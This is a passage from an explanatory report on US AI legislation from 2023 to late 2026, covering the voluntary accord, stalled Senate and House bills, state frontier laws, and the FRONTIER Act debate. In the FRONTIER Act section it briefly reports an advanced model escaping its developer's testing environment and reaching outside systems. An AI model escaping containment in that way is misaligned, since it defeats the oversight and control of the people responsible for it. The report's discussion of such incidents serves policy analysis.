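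| EO 14409 | Developers of models that the NSA finds have advanced cyber abilities | Up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners | No penalty in the order |
| 2026 accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, a checking team, an outside auditor and board oversight | No clear penalty |

All of the accord's six companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. The other 11 signatories from 2023, including Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign the accord. Section 4.2, by contrast, did not depend on a company's agreement to take part.

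The accord has stronger verification than the 2023 commitments. One criticism in 2023 was that companies had no way to prove they had done enough, and an independent auditor could supply that proof. How much this helps depends on who sees the findings, and under the accord auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. That may help directors restrain executives but doesn't by itself inform the public. The accord's four layers also include no counterpart to the 2023 pledges to mark AI-generated content, research bias and publish reports on what models can do.

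A company that backs out is in much the same legal position as it was in July 2023. It might face a complaint that it had misled the public, or political pressure from a White House that has already used export controls against one developer. With section 4.2 of the executive order revoked, it would have no federal duty to report on the training and testing of its most powerful models.

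## The promised legislation: Congress from 2023 to December 2026

The White House made its most public appeal for a law when Biden signed EO 14110. "We need Congress to act," he said, according to the White House transcript. But the only bills he then described were those he had already requested in July, on personal data and advertising to children.

Biden deferred to Schumer on AI itself, saying the Senate leader had "developed legislation" to harness it safely. This was premature, as Schumer told reporters the same day that his group's discussions were "helping us prepare legislation", according to Axios. The next day Biden met the group, made up of Schumer, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

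In his State of the Union address in March 2024, Biden asked Congress to protect children's privacy online and ban AI voice impersonations. His chief of staff had said in July 2023 that the government needed new authority to hold companies accountable, but the administration is not known to have sent Congress a draft bill granting it. Biden is also not known to have endorsed any of the bills that would have regulated developers of advanced AI. Officials may have helped senators privately, and Biden's endorsement might have lost a bill Republican votes.

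### Schumer's forums and roadmap

Schumer had announced his "SAFE Innovation" framework in June 2023, a month before the White House's promise. It set out broad aims, such as security, accountability and the ability to explain an AI system's answers, but included no draft legislation. From September to December, he and his three colleagues held nine "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from technology executives, researchers, and labor and civil rights leaders.

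The forums were closed to the public and the press. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked Schumer in June 2023 to hold public hearings instead. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that the secrecy helped doom the legislation because voters and journalists learned little about the proposals or the need for them. The secrecy was probably a minor cause, since other Senate committees held public hearings on AI throughout 2023, including one in May at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for licensing.

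In May 2024 the four senators published a "roadmap" for AI policy. They recommended raising federal spending on non-military AI research to at least $32 billion a year. On safety, they asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require companies to test a model before releasing it. The question was sensible, but ten months after the White House had promised to pursue legislation, the Senate group was still leaving the drafting to others.

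### Where the bills stopped

Members of both parties had meanwhile written bills of their own. The table lists the main ones from the Congress of 2023–24.

| Proposal | What it would have done | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Require developers of the most advanced models to get a license from an independent body | The senators never introduced it as a bill |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Require risk assessments, and self-certification for the systems with the most serious effects | A Senate committee approved it in July 2024; no floor vote |
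| Future of AI Innovation Act | Give the AI Safety Institute a basis in statute | A Senate committee approved it in July 2024; no floor vote |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates | A Senate committee approved it in May 2024; a Republican objection blocked quick passage in July |
| American Privacy Rights Act | Limit the personal data that companies collect | A House committee canceled its vote in June 2024 |
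| Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act | Ban advertising targeted at children and teenagers, among other things | The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024; no House vote |

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework came closest to the "binding obligations" the White House had written about in July 2023, but it remained an outline. In December 2024, with only weeks left in that Congress, five senators introduced a bill on the biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks of the most advanced models.

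The House was even slower. Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in February 2024, under Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, both of California. The task force published its report, with 89 recommendations, on December 17, a little over a month before Biden left office. The members favored gradual, sector-by-sector regulation through existing agencies and did not propose a licensing system or a general AI statute.

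### Why no law came

Divided control of Congress, the most obvious explanation, only partly accounts for the failure to pass the promised legislation. It fits the children's privacy package, which passed the Democratic Senate by a huge margin and died in the Republican House. It doesn't explain why the Senate never voted on a broad AI bill. Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule, although his 51-seat majority would have needed nine Republican votes to reach the 60 that most legislation requires. Republicans also passed no general AI statute in 2025 and 2026, when they held both chambers and the White House.

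Disagreement over what the law should do probably mattered more. Senators who agreed that AI needed rules had proposed policies as different as licenses, self-certification and research money. Schumer called AI "about the hardest thing" he had tried to legislate on, because it was complicated, touched every part of society and kept changing.

Axios described industry lobbying as a major reason that technology bills repeatedly fail, but so few AI bills came near a vote that it is difficult to say which ones lobbying stopped. Axios also reported that Meta, Google and Amazon belonged both to groups that welcomed EO 14110 and to NetChoice, a trade association that attacked it as "red tape". A company could therefore support oversight in public while an association it helped to fund opposed the details.

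The 2024 election made AI legislation harder to pass. Republicans had promised in their platform to cancel Biden's order, and after they won both chambers and the presidency in November, they had little reason to compromise with the outgoing majority. According to Hickok and Rotenberg, Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. That is one side's account, though waiting would have been rational for a party about to take control.

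### One narrow law, and a fight over the states

Congress did pass one binding law on a misuse of AI. Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025, after the House approved it 409–2. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement, which took effect a year after the signing.

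The United States therefore has at least one federal AI law, but the act's duties fall on the people who post the images and the platforms that carry them. It does not require companies training advanced models to test them or report what they find.

In 2025, Congress argued mostly about whether to preempt state AI laws. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years, with no federal rules to take their place. The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Republican leaders tried again in the autumn, through the annual defense bill, and failed.

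Trump then turned to an executive order, EO 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened some states' broadband funding. Because a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, he directed his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

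### The state laws at stake

By the summer of 2026, three states had passed laws regulating "frontier" developers, which build the most advanced AI models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the laws' main requirements.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
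| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws are fairly modest, which is partly why they passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while those close to what companies already did had become law. California's governor had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Even so, the three laws impose duties that the federal government does not, so a weak federal law that displaced them could leave developers with fewer obligations.

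### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats. EO 14110 had not survived a change of administration, and in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argued that rules written by both parties would be durable enough to survive one.

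The draft covered developers whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They would have to publish plans for dealing with "catastrophic risk", which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a developer that broke the safety requirements could owe up to $1 million a day.

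Developers would also have to hire private inspectors, which the draft called independent verification organizations, to judge whether the developers' plans reduced the risks enough. CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, would license the inspectors, and its authorized budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

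In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people and companies use AI. Trahan's office said that the draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data and part of another California law on watermarks. It said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Roll Call pointed out that the draft made no such distinction. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise concluded that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws. Much of their content would have continued as federal law, but states could not have gone further until the three years ended.

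Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum into a maximum. Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, the institute where Charlie Bullock works, thought the draft was the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

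### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors revised the safety provisions for seven weeks and introduced them on July 23 as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). That week an advanced model had escaped its developer's testing environment and reached outside systems. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, cited the escape as the kind of incident companies should have to disclose.

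The FRONTIER Act would set tiered requirements, with the most for the largest developers. Those developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and another sponsor, said that coverage depends on how much a company invests in AI research and development (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

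This would go well beyond section 4.2 of Biden's order. Outsiders would check the companies' work, and the government could halt a model's deployment. The developer would still make the first decision on whether to release it, weighing the benefits against the risks. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that companies have a strong incentive to get that decision wrong.

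Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements that Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office published. Such a collection leaves out opponents, but several of the supporters in it had reservations, and Bullock himself thought passing the bill would be "a pretty heavy lift".

Preemption remained the main dispute. The new clause is narrower than the June version, and the sponsors intend it to create a single national standard for transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk. It would probably override stronger state rules on those subjects. The clause has no expiry date, whereas the June version would have lapsed after three years. ARI feared that loose drafting could extend the clause to state laws protecting patients and consumers.

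Timing may be the more serious problem. The bill would override state laws as soon as it took effect, but ARI expected the federal system of private inspectors to take years to set up. Illinois developers are due to begin annual audits in 2028, so the bill could cancel that requirement before its replacement was ready. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal system is ready. That change would remove much of the objection while doing little to weaken a national standard.

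### From the September warnings to the election

In August, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pushed for a September committee vote and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence, and interest in several older bills revived.

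Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked Senate leaders for a vote on a bill they had introduced in 2025. It would create a Department of Energy testing program for advanced AI and forbid developers to deploy a covered system unless they took part. The bill is stricter than the FRONTIER Act but less strict than the licensing the two senators proposed in 2023. Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran promoted a bill to require a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut down an AI system.

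The leaders who controlled the agenda were not persuaded. Johnson signaled that the House would not act before its six-week election recess and said that Congress should not "smother American innovation". Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with six companies.

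Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The House did pass a bill requiring state regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election. Such a measure would put no safety duties on developers.

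### The position in early December 2026

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. No general AI statute is known to have passed in the meantime. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches as still in committee. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January will expire, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

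The annual defense bill was the most likely route to a last-minute law, because Congress passes one every year and often attaches unrelated measures. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved their versions by mid-October. The bill was still pending a month later. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged lawmakers to keep restrictions on AI chip exports out of it. Those restrictions would affect who can buy the chips but would not require American developers to test or report on their models.

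Senate Democrats were already arguing about what to do next. In a letter dated November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado told the two candidates for majority leader that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked for outside evaluation of AI models and a special committee on AI, and suggested that Congress consider banning systems that improve themselves without human control. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer for the post, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations and legal liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

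Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even then, they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of both chambers. Trump's wish to preempt state laws gives Democrats something to bargain with, but many of the groups that most want a federal law also defend the states' right to pass stricter ones.
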